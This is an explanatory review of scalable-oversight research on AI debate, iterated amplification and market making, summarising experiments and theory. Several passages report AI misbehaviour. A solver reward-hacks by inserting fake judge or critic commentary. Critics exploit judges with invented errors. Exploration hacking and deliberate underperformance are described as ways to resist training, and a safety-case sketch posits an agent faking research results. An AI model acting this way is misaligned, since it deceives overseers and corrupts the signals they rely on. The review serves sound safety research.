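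Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. They first grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and combined their verdicts. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the figure after the debate to 65.3%.

Majority voting exaggerates how much individual judges improve, because it moves a group's accuracy further from 50%. If three independent judges are each right 45% of the time, their majority is right only 43% of the time, but if each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time. In these groups, individual accuracy rose by 13 points and majority accuracy by 19.

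Discussing the debate in groups of two to four didn't make people more accurate. Their accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. During the discussion, 4.7% of people corrected a mistake and 5.5% gave up a right answer. Average confidence still rose from 65.8 to 71.1 out of 100.

In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, some prompted with true beliefs and some with false ones, judges tended to conform to the majority. When they discussed the debate after reading it, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Minority judges gave up right answers more often (25.8%) than wrong ones (17.7%), although they had been more confident when they were right.

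Requiring these panels to agree made them less accurate. When most judges on a panel started with a true belief, the panel was right 92.6% of the time after the debate and 81.9% after being told to reach a consensus. Carro and colleagues counted panels that failed to agree as wrong, which may account for part of the drop.

Panels of different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones (27.8% against 11.1%). With three judges, the pattern was similar but could have been due to chance. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different demographic persona, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven didn't reliably improve accuracy under any of the protocols.

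These results give some support to the case for diverse juries, but they don't test its central claim. The debaters had to defend statements the researchers had written in advance, so they couldn't look for a jury's weak points, which training would give them an incentive to do.

### Does the exchange itself help?

A judge may do better after a debate even if the back-and-forth contributed nothing. Elasky and colleagues tested this by removing every speech after the openings, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first response. In the three pairs where debate helped, the scores with and without rebuttals were statistically indistinguishable, and the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time, so nearly all the benefit came from one independent critique.

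The gain from an independent check didn't come simply from giving the judge more to read. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues also tried two consultants, each defending its own solution. Compared with a single consultant, this made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score by 5.6 points.

The experiments with people don't separate these effects. Judges answered, read three rounds of argument and answered again, so some might have changed their minds just by thinking about the question for longer. Guessing again is unlikely to explain the whole result in Carro and colleagues' debates. Of the 23 people who switched, 19 moved to the right answer. If switching were unrelated to the truth, we would expect about 13 or 14, because more people started wrong than right. The arguments probably helped, but this result doesn't show whether the replies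 did.

Comparing debate with consultancy doesn't settle the matter either, because consultancy removes the opposing side. A consultant arguing for a false answer might have persuaded fewer judges to abandon the correct one if those judges had also read a single opposing statement. Researchers could test this by showing some judges only the two opening statements and others the whole debate. A third group could answer twice with no arguments in between.

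Rebuttals may still matter for longer problems. A critic of a program can often give a failing input in its first message, and the judge can check it immediately. But finding the mistake in a count over a million numbers takes about twenty rounds of halving, and the debates in these recent experiments had only two or three rounds.

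## Iterated amplification and market making as remedies

A debater that abandons its answer loses to an opponent defending another one. Iterated amplification and market making avoid this because neither requires a model to defend a fixed answer. In iterated amplification, a model learns answers to large questions from its own answers to smaller ones, and revises them when the smaller answers improve. In market making, one model predicts what a judge will end up believing, and another looks for arguments that would prove the prediction wrong.

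### Learning from a person with helpers

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification for questions that a person can neither answer alone nor judge the answers to. It works as follows:

1. A person receives a question and thinks of smaller questions that would help to answer it.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
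3. The person combines these subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give the combined answer directly, without any help.
5. The process repeats with the improved model.

A second model learns to imitate how the person asks subquestions and combines the answers, so the person has to handle only a small share of the questions.

In one example, the person compares two designs for a city's transit system. They might ask copies of the model about each design's cost, risks and usefulness to different groups, then decide how much each consideration matters. This last step involves value judgements, which the model is meant to learn along with the facts.

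The method relies on a person doing better with several copies of the model than one copy does alone. The improvement can be small and inefficient. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from.

### How a correction reaches the final answer

Suppose a person can add two numbers but can't count primes. The first model counts primes correctly over short ranges but gives a count of five for the primes up to 10, because it includes 9. Each later model learns the combined answers perfectly.

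| Question | First model | Person with first model (second model learns this) | Person with second model (third model learns this) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes up to 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Primes from 6 to 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Primes up to 10 | 5 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Primes from 11 to 20 | 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Primes up to 20 | 9 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

In the first generation, the person asks the first model how many primes are in each half of the range up to 20, hears 5 and 4, and answers 9. But the training also includes the question about primes up to 10, which the person splits too, getting 4. The second model therefore gives the right count up to 10 and the wrong one up to 20. In the next generation, the person asks the same two questions, hears 4 and 4, and answers 8.

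Nobody told the model that nine was wrong, and it lost nothing by changing its answer. But the correction depended on the model practising the smaller question separately. Christiano and colleagues say the training questions must cover every subquestion that comes up, which would be the designers' responsibility in a realistic system.

They tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model has to give an item's position after up to 63 moves. To find an item's position after 20 moves, the overseer asks where it is after 10, then where an item in that position would be after 10 more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the right answers, but it used about twice as much computation per question.

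The overseer in these experiments was a hand-written program. It had to break down between 6,000 and 24,000 questions per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples with correct answers. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.

In another task, finding the first step on the shortest path between two points, the overseer asked the model the original question rather than a smaller one. It then picked an alternative, either by asking again or by choosing a neighbouring point at random. If both were possible first steps, it asked the model how far each was from the destination and kept the closer one. (The paper's outline measures the distance from a different point, which must be a slip.) The model could thus improve an answer by repeatedly comparing it with alternatives, provided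 its distance estimates were good enough to choose between them.

### Who has to find the right questions

Training might continue until the model gives the same answer as a person who can consult it. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(*M*) for a person answering questions with access to a model *M*, so at this point

*M* = Amp(*M*).

The ideal version is HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can put questions to copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on. Some researchers treat HCH's answers as the gold standard for amplification or debate. Demski is unsure about this, because if the person has a false belief, all the copies have it too.

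HCH can give good answers only if people can reach them by dividing questions into parts, an idea known as *factored cognition*. A comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* separates two versions of this hypothesis:

- **Strong:** for any question, a person can either answer it correctly or divide it into subquestions and combine the subanswers into the right answer.
- **Weak:** for any question, some way of dividing it exists that a person can check. The person can verify the simplest answers, and can verify each larger answer if the answers below it are correct. The person also never accepts a wrong answer on the basis of correct subanswers.

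Amplification needs the strong version because the person has to find the subquestions. Debate needs only the weak version, but its debaters must be capable enough to find the subquestions.

Suppose the question is whether 8,633 is prime. In debate, a debater can say that it equals 89 × 97, and the judge only has to multiply to check the claim. In amplification, the person has to think of a useful question. Asking about smaller and smaller ranges of possible factors would work here, but a number with hundreds of digits would have far too many ranges to search.

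Irving similarly wrote, in an online comment comparing the two methods, that a person may struggle to ask the subquestion that reveals a flaw. He also thought it was too early to tell the methods apart in practice. Christiano and colleagues expect that a sophisticated model could eventually suggest the subquestions itself. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) proposes training a stronger AI to divide tasks into parts that a human-level AI can judge. People would then not have to find the parts themselves, but they would need some reason to trust the AI's division.

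### Mistakes that more training doesn't remove

Larger answers depend on many smaller ones, so small errors add up. In the task with 64 items, each answer combines two subanswers. If 1% of the simplest answers were wrong at random, an answer five levels up would depend on 32 of them and would be right about 72% of the time, compared with about 97% if the error rate were 0.1%. Christiano and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy at each further level, but errors of this kind shrink as the model gets better at the simple questions.

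Circular mistakes are harder to remove. A reader of Hubinger's work on market making gave the example of a model that outputs 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8. A person who asks for 8 − 5 might check the answer by asking for 2 + 5, get 8, and conclude that 2 is right. A person who starts with 2 + 5 might check the answer by asking for 8 − 5, get 2, and conclude that 8 is right. The model then trains on both wrong answers again. These answers satisfy *M* = Amp(*M*), so more training won't change them.

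This can't happen in the prime-counting example, where every subquestion covers a smaller range and the smallest can be checked directly. Hubinger agreed that amplification needs subquestions to be smaller, because otherwise there may be several stable sets of answers and nothing to ensure that training reaches the right one. It is obvious which question is smaller for sums, but often not for questions about policy or ethics. Debate has some protection, since an opponent can show the judge a whole circle of claims if it fits into the transcript. In amplification, people answering subquestions lower down may never see the question that started the circle.

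Barnes and Christiano also hold that obfuscated arguments limit amplification, because the person can't reject a combined answer if nobody can find the false subanswer.

### Letting amplification and debate help each other

Demski suggests combining the methods by giving a debate's judge access to the previous generation's debate system. A judge who doubts a claim could start a smaller debate about it and use the result. Once trained, the new system would help judge the next generation.

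Demski's own form of debate especially needs this. He wants judges to assess each claim on its merits, without assuming that a debater could defend it if challenged. This protects them from some lies but limits them to claims they can check. Smaller debates would let them check more claims, but a wrong verdict from the old system would then become evidence in training the new one. Demski says such a procedure would need its own safety argument.

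Hubinger's *Synthesizing amplification and debate* combines the two kinds of training in one model. Copies of the model debate, each proposing an answer. The model then learns partly by imitating the answer of the person it helped, as in amplification, and partly from a reward for winning, as in debate. The designers can gradually shift the weight from imitation to winning.

The reward signal still gives a mistaken debater a reason to keep defending its answer, while the imitation signal trains it to give whatever answer the person reached, even when that was the opponent's. The balance between the two signals would therefore affect how willingly debaters concede, though the person's mistakes would affect both.

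Amplification can also come close to debate without this mixture. Suppose the model gives two answers, and a person picks the better one after asking copies of the model subquestions. If the model gets a reward for the preferred answer, the main remaining difference is that the person chooses what to ask, while in debate the debaters choose what to argue about.

### When the model supplies the subanswers

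Researchers have tested debate more than amplification or market making. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) lists both among the proposals for supervising stronger models, but the earlier experiments it describes are all about debate.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested something close to a single round of amplification. The 3,957 questions included factual questions and questions about whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Gemini divided each task into subtasks and answered each one several times. If its answers mostly agreed, the human rater saw a pre-filled answer and could edit it. Otherwise, the rater had to answer the subtask themselves. Gemini then divided the task further or combined the answers for the rater to review.

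The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with it. With help, the raters' accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on questions that Gemini had got right when answering alone, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those it had got wrong.

These figures imply that Gemini alone was right about 63.4% of the time. If it had learned the assisted raters' answers perfectly, it would have corrected mistakes on 8.0% of the questions and made new ones on 6.9%, a net gain of about one percentage point. Amplification can work with small gains, but a gain this small could be due to chance. The raters had also become worse at catching the mistakes that were most important to correct through training.

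One reason may be that the raters had little left to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, and 86.5% of sessions had none left for the rater to answer. Raters' accuracy at recognising detailed unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 84.9%.

The experiment isn't a full test of amplification, because the model chose the subtasks and the researchers didn't train it on the combined answers. Gemini could also search the web when it answered some of the questions alone, but not when it helped the raters. Shi and colleagues say their results compare conditions but don't establish what the help caused.

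### Predicting where the judge will end up

Hubinger proposed market making in *AI safety via market making* (2020). The *forecaster* predicts the opinion that a judge will hold after hearing all the arguments. The *adversary* sees this prediction and writes whatever argument would move the judge furthest from it. The forecaster then predicts again, and the two repeat this until the predictions stop changing. The adversary isn't assigned a side, so it can argue for yes in one round and no in the next.

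Suppose the forecaster says there is a 70% chance that the answer to a question is yes. The adversary finds an argument that moves the judge to 40%, and nobody has a reply, so 40% is the judge's final opinion. If the adversary's pay is the size of the shift, it earns 0.3. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the forecaster's opening prediction scores

0.4 ln 0.7 + 0.6 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.865.

Had it said 40%, it would have scored

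0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.6 ln 0.6 ≈ −0.673.

Training therefore teaches the forecaster to start at 40%. The adversary then earns nothing from this argument, because the forecast already accounts for it.

Suppose the adversary finds a reply to its own argument that moves the judge back to 65%. The forecaster learns to start at 65% and stay there when it sees the first argument, because it predicts the reply. The first argument would still move a judge who heard nothing else, but it doesn't change the forecast of the judge's final opinion, so the adversary should no longer have a reason to make arguments that only work until someone answers them.

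The name "market making" comes from prediction markets, where people buy and sell shares that pay $1 if something turns out to be true. When a yes share costs 70 cents, a no share costs 30 cents. A trader with an argument that will lower the price of yes to 40 cents can buy no at 30 cents and sell it at 60. If the price has settled, probably no trader has such an argument left.

It matters that the forecaster predicts the final opinion. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, describe a seller of information who knows two facts about an event that the buyer thinks is 10% likely. The first fact alone would raise this to 40%, but both together would raise it only to 20%. Judged immediately by the logarithmic rule, the first fact seems to be worth about 0.31 nats to the buyer, and both facts about 0.04. (The paper's own figures count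 only the case where the event happens, but the first fact alone still scores higher.) A seller paid on this basis earns more by hiding the second fact, so a fair payment has to wait until the buyer has heard both.

After training, the developers keep the forecaster and discard the adversary. The forecaster can then immediately predict the judge's final opinion. For questions without a yes-or-no answer, Hubinger suggests having it predict the words of the judge's final answer.

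### Why a settled opinion can be false

The adversary is rewarded for finding any argument that would move the judge away from the forecast, so with a perfect adversary the forecast can settle only on an opinion that no further argument would shift. Hubinger thinks this may be better than what debate achieves, because debate presents only the best arguments for two positions. But as he acknowledges, such an opinion isn't necessarily true. People might find some false argument more convincing than any correct one, even after hearing every reply.

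A limit on the number of arguments can also leave the judge with a wrong answer. Suppose both models can see 100 coins, 60 of which show heads. The judge sees only one coin per argument and assumes that half of the unseen coins show heads. The judge's estimate starts at 50 and rises by half a coin for each head the adversary reveals. If the limit is ten arguments, the estimate can't exceed 55, so a forecaster that predicts the judge perfectly will underestimate the number of heads.

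Sometimes the true answer takes too much effort to defend. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend market making to other decisions by letting copies of an AI add information in turn, then rewarding each copy for how much its information seems to have improved the decision. In equilibrium, the first copy gives the most valuable-looking information that no later copy can profitably answer, and the others stay silent. In their example, the judge wrongly prefers option 0. An easily stated fact points to option 1, but another easily stated fact seems to refute it, and explaining why the refutation fails would take far more effort than the decision is worth. The first copy therefore leaves out the true and useful fact, and the judge stays with option 0. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove, but haven't yet proved, that the loss can't exceed some measure of the effort needed to defend the right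 answer.

Readers of Hubinger's proposal raised two further problems. The adversary might say something that makes the judge stop reading, after which further arguments have no effect. Some questions may also take too long to settle. One reader imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea, which people have now argued about for centuries. Hubinger would train only on questions where the predictions settle, but he says nobody can tell in advance how the forecaster would then answer questions that take much longer to settle.

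The predictions may also never settle. In the coin example, an adversary that reveals coins at random moves the judge's estimate every time, in a direction the forecaster can't predict. The adversary may do better by staying unpredictable, because the forecaster would learn to anticipate a predictable adversary, which would then stop earning reward.

Hubinger replied that the adversary should be *myopic*, maximising its reward for the current argument without considering how its habits affect the forecaster. A myopic adversary would also have no reason to split an argument into small pieces to earn a reward for each. He admitted that ordinary training doesn't guarantee myopia, and suggested that a person assisted by the forecaster could inspect both models for signs of longer-term planning.

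### The dispute over what market making can solve

One reader argued that market making is much weaker than debate. Suppose a judge can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a million numbers. In a debate, the debaters can find a mistake in about twenty rounds by repeatedly halving the list. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust the adversary about the sum of half the list, so the adversary would need about a million arguments. This would limit market making to the complexity class NP, while debate reaches PSPACE.

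Hubinger answered that the adversary can quote the forecaster's own predictions on other questions. Suppose the list is 3, 5, 2, 7 and the forecaster wrongly says the sum is 20. The adversary points out that the forecaster gives 8 for the first two numbers and 9 for the last two. The judge adds these and moves to 17. The judge can check lists of one number directly, so to avoid being exploited the forecaster has to get those right, then lists of two, and then longer lists. Once the adversary has no such argument left, the forecaster gives the right sum for any list immediately.

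Hubinger first thought that market making could solve every problem a computer can solve. That claim assumes a judge who can reliably refer to objects too large to read. His later *Weak HCH accesses EXP* places market making and one form of amplification at EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. EXP lies between PSPACE, the class for ordinary debate, and NEXP, the class for debate with cross-examination. These results assume models that perform perfectly at their tasks.

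The reader objected that the judge now has to trust unchecked predictions, many of which will be wrong during training. The adversary could quote a wrong one, or use circular claims like those about 8 − 5 and 2 + 5. It could also argue from a small sample. Suppose a list of 100 numbers adds up to about 1,000. The adversary says that it picked two numbers at random, found 20 and 30, and therefore expects a total of 2,500. If this changes the judge's estimate at all, the adversary is rewarded. Hubinger replied that another argument could undo the effect. The reader answered that this other argument would have to fit into the same limited transcript.

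Hubinger's proof seems sound for a judge who accepts only two kinds of argument about ever-shorter lists. It applies much less to a person who listens to ordinary arguments about questions with no clear smaller parts. Both sides said they would like experiments.

### Market making without a separate judge

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) showed in a small demonstration that language models could play the roles, but hadn't yet implemented the reinforcement learning. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger experiment on questions about facts, common sense and ethics. One copy of a model gave an answer, its reasoning and a probability. Another copy wrote one sentence to move that probability as far as possible, and the first copy answered again. The exchange stopped after ten answers, or once the last three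 probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

The table shows the average change in accuracy from the first answer to the last, in percentage points.

| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, common sense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

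The averages combine very different results. Qwen 8B gained between 11 and 18 points on every test, while both gpt-oss models lost accuracy on four of the five. Most of Llama's gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, came from the 70B model.

These experiments leave out the central part of Hubinger's scheme. There was no separate judge, so the first copy gave its own opinion of the answer instead of predicting a judge's final opinion. Neither copy received any training, so the first didn't learn to anticipate arguments and the second didn't learn which arguments work. The procedure is closer to multi-agent debate. It's unclear how much the arguments contributed, because the experiments don't include a comparison in which the model answers several times and the final answer is chosen by vote. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, but don't give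 the debate results behind this figure.

Their stopping rule is also quite loose. Probabilities of 0.42, 0.51 and 0.60 would count as settled, even though the answer has changed from no to yes and the probability is still rising.

When the first answer is both right and completely certain, the second copy's instructions also require it to argue for the wrong answer, since that is the only way to change the first. In Hubinger's scheme, the forecaster should learn to ignore arguments that wouldn't survive a reply. A model without this training has only its existing judgement to resist them, which may be one reason some of the models ended up with worse answers than they started with.

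## Revising answers between debates through reinforcement learning

Irving and colleagues accept that debaters have no reason to admit mistakes during a debate. They rely instead on training, where losing changes what the model says next time. Kenton and colleagues go further in a post about their 2026 training experiment. After training, they keep only the solver's opening answer and discard the critic and any later turns. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as hard as possible regardless of the facts, and they accept that it may lie because they only need the solver's first answer to be right.

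### From the verdict to a different answer

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different responses, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Suppose a model that is asked for the number of primes up to 20 answers nine 70% of the time and eight, the right answer, 30% of the time. The judge lets nine win 30% of its debates and eight win 80%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the model's average reward is

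0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45.

The reward for nine is 0.15 below this average, and the reward for eight is 0.35 above it. In a simple version of the method, each answer has a score, and the gap between the two scores sets the odds between the answers. One training step lowers the score for nine by 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105 and raises the score for eight by 0.3 × 0.35, which is also 0.105. The model's chance of saying nine then falls from 70% to about 65%, and keeps falling if the pattern of verdicts stays the same.

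This works only if the judge accepts eight more often than nine, though the judge needn't be right most of the time. If it accepted eight in 40% of debates and nine in 10%, the model would still learn to say eight. The model also has to say eight now and then. If it does so once in a million attempts, training will almost never include a debate that eight wins.

Above all, the model has to choose its own answer for reinforcement learning to revise it. If the experimenter assigns the answers, a model that keeps losing debates when it defends the answer nine only learns to argue better for nine.

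### Training debaters to argue either side

Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters to argue for assigned answers in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The debaters were copies of Llama3-8B, a small open model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts. The questions were about short stories that only the debaters could read.

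At each debater turn, the system generated two speeches for the same side and continued the debate from each. It used the judge's final confidence to estimate which speech was better, and trained the model to prefer it. Both speeches defended the same answer, so the training never compared different answers.

After this training, the model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. The judge also became 4 percentage points more accurate when it read debates between the fully trained models, although nobody had told the models which answers were right. An earlier attempt to train debaters showed no significant gain. Models trained as lone consultants also became more persuasive, but they did not make the judge more accurate.

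The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before training, which probably helped the judge. Their replies to each other seem to have mattered little, since the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, where neither side could answer the other.

The 4-point gain was in the judge's accuracy. Nothing in the training would have made the trained model more likely to answer one of these questions correctly if asked directly.

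### A solver that chooses its own answer

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues does measure whether the model's own answers improve. Their solver, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, worked on competition mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not trained during the experiment. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that but soon exceeded it.

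The researchers compared three sources of reward:

- In the baseline, the judge read the solution alone and decided whether the final answer was right. This is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.
- In debate, a critic first wrote a short objection, and the judge read both. One model learned both roles.
- For an approximate upper limit, a program compared the final answer with the known one.

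The first two used the known answers only to measure progress. The table shows the highest accuracy each kind of training reached on problems the model hadn't trained on.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, solution and critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers, though that is only 2.1 percentage points.

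After its accuracy peaked, the baseline solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving more problems. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. This difference matters more than the peak itself, because developers can't see when accuracy peaks on tasks without an answer key, so they need a method that is safe to keep running.

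Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts 65 of these and 10 of the wrong ones scores 0.63. If it later accepts 69 right ones and 25 wrong ones, the solver's reward rises from 75% to 94%, but the coefficient drops to 0.29. In the baseline, the reward likewise rose as the coefficient fell, but the coefficient held steady for much longer under debate.

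The baseline solver's main trick was to insert commentary written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Solvers trained with a critic didn't pick up these habits, though they still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

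### How far to trust the result

The size of the gain is less certain than the reported 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak suggests. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. It also combines three baseline runs with four debate runs that used different word limits or prompts. The upper limit comes from a single run.

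Debate also trained more slowly than the baseline. It was unstable at the baseline's learning rate, so the researchers used a quarter of that rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training might delay reward hacking as well as progress. It wouldn't easily explain debate's higher peak, but training the baseline at the same slow rate would make the comparison fairer.

Several other experiments also suggest that the critic made a difference. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking than in the baseline. Requiring the solver to write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. In preliminary runs, critics that didn't train alongside the solver brought no improvement over the baseline.

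Rebuttals became more useful when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning at length and limited its response to under 50 words. One critique then helped less, but adding a rebuttal from the solver brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals added almost nothing with untrained debaters, and Kenton and colleagues saw no benefit from them with their normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter mainly when the judge can't check the work alone.

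In another test, the prompt told the solver to give a wrong final answer. The solver obeyed at first but learned to ignore the instruction during training, and its peak accuracy was close to the usual level with or without a critic. Reward clearly changed the model's answers here, but the test is mild because a model that follows a misleading prompt may be much easier to correct than one that learned to mislead during earlier training.

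With only a fifth of the problems to train on, the solver trained on known answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. That gap in reward grew much less for the baseline solver. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each one. If so, a few wrong verdicts could affect the model's answers to many other questions, which is a worry for any training on verdicts.

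### When the critic exploits the judge

A critic has the same reason as a solver to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Critics still used emphatic formatting and demanded that the judge reject the solution, and with the weakened judge they often made up errors.

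Kenton and colleagues now think that training with debate will produce debaters that exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them. A word limit is one such restriction, but it also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake, and a limit that suits competition mathematics may be far too short for a research plan.

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time, also with a weaker judge. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver became more accurate, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse. The problems were easier, and the model could already solve most of them, which Kenton and colleagues think is why Wells and colleagues restricted the length of its reasoning. This makes it hard to compare the sizes of the effects in the two studies.

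Answers can improve even while verdicts get worse, because the solver learns from the difference between its rewards for right and wrong solutions. Suppose exaggerated critiques make the judge reject 60% of right solutions and 90% of wrong ones. Most right solutions lose, but they still win four times as often as wrong ones, so the solver gets more reward by answering correctly. If the critic could make the judge reject everything, this difference would disappear and the solver would learn nothing.

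A debate can therefore be useful for training even when its verdict is unreliable. This holds only while the critic's tricks work better against wrong answers than against right ones, and developers who don't know the correct answers would struggle to tell when that stopped being true.

### Learning from verdicts alone

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* studies how many wrong answers a model must give before it learns the right ones from a judge's verdicts. In its setting, yes-or-no questions arrive one at a time. For each question, a proposer answers, the proposer and a responder exchange a fixed number of arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters are never told the true answer.

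The debaters also don't know how the judge decides, so they have to learn both what is true and what will convince the judge. They start with a set of possible judges that includes the real one, and use the verdicts to rule out the others. The theory assumes that the real judge follows a fixed rule, and that a proposer that knew the judge perfectly could always defend the right answer and never the wrong one.

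The main theorem concerns debaters that cooperate to learn. It defines the *debate learning dimension*, *d*, as the smallest number of mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee never to exceed, whatever the sequence of questions, arguments and verdicts. If *d* is infinite, no such learner can guarantee that its mistakes will ever stop.

When the debaters oppose each other, the result depends on how the responder measures success. In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and the proposer can use a strong argument or a weak one. The judge announces the right answer if the argument is strong, whatever the responder says, and the responder's answer if it is weak. The proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument, keeps them while it wins, and tries another combination when it loses.

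The proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the responder always agrees, a proposer that starts this way wins every debate and never corrects itself. If the responder always disagrees, the proposer loses with every combination except the right answer and the strong argument, which it finds after an average of 1.5 losses.

A responder that only limits its losses in the worst case has no reason to prefer disagreeing, because a perfect proposer would beat it every time anyway. To fix this, the theory counts only avoidable losses, a measure called *regret*. The number of wrong answers can't exceed the proposer's regret plus the responder's. This is a good reason to want a critic that objects, even if it is sometimes wrong. In this example, a critic that concedes too easily stops the solver from learning.

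Opposition can still be worse than cooperation. In another example, the debaters know the answer to nearly every question but not which argument will convince the judge. The proposer can lose half of those debates however well it plays, so the regret guarantee allows wrong answers in up to half the rounds. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Kenton and colleagues didn't test a cooperative critic, so we can't tell from their experiment which arrangement is better in practice.

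The theoretical results are least encouraging when judges make mistakes. If *k* verdicts are wrong, then on some problems every learner must make a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. With *d* = 10, each wrong verdict could lead to several wrong answers. Learning from debate lacks a guarantee found in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each question and the share of wrong answers can eventually fall to the share of wrong labels.

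These results describe what an ideal learner could infer from verdicts. A language model doesn't keep a list of every judge that fits its past debates, so the theory can't predict how quickly Gemini would learn. But the theory does suggest that a slightly unreliable judge may be a bigger problem for training than for a single debate.

### What must hold for training to produce honesty

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would need to show before relying on this kind of training. Its example is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

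1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small while the model is in use.
4. The errors that remain can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers. The solver in the 2026 experiment still gave incorrect answers about a quarter of the time at its peak. Most of those errors had little to do with the judge, since training on known answers left 22.7% of answers wrong.

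Kenton and colleagues have some evidence for the first claim. They tested solvers from different points in training against critics from slightly earlier and later points. The solver kept improving until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign that they were cycling through strategies. This suggests that training had settled, but a very different strategy might still have beaten both debaters.

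The sketch's main concern is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training can't reinforce them. A model that wanted to keep saying nine could avoid ever saying eight. One proposed check is to hold the solver fixed and train the critic further. If the solver's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that it wasn't exploration hacking. Brown, Kirch and colleagues tried to create models that deliberately underperform in debates on certain topics, which would let researchers test such checks. The experiment with misleading prompts provides little evidence about exploration hacking, because its solvers weren't trying to resist training.

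The second claim requires a protocol that handles obfuscated arguments and a judge without serious systematic errors. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to handle obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained agents in that protocol on long texts with checkable answers. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory's assumptions but still report misaligned incentives. The unrestricted critics in the 2026 experiment quickly found a systematic error in the judge, which favoured longer critiques.

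According to the sketch, random errors by the judge should average out during training. The learnability theory gives some reason to doubt this. In one of its examples, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average if every verdict is correct. If the judge makes an average of *k* randomly chosen errors, the debaters make at least 1.5*k* mistakes on average, whatever they do.

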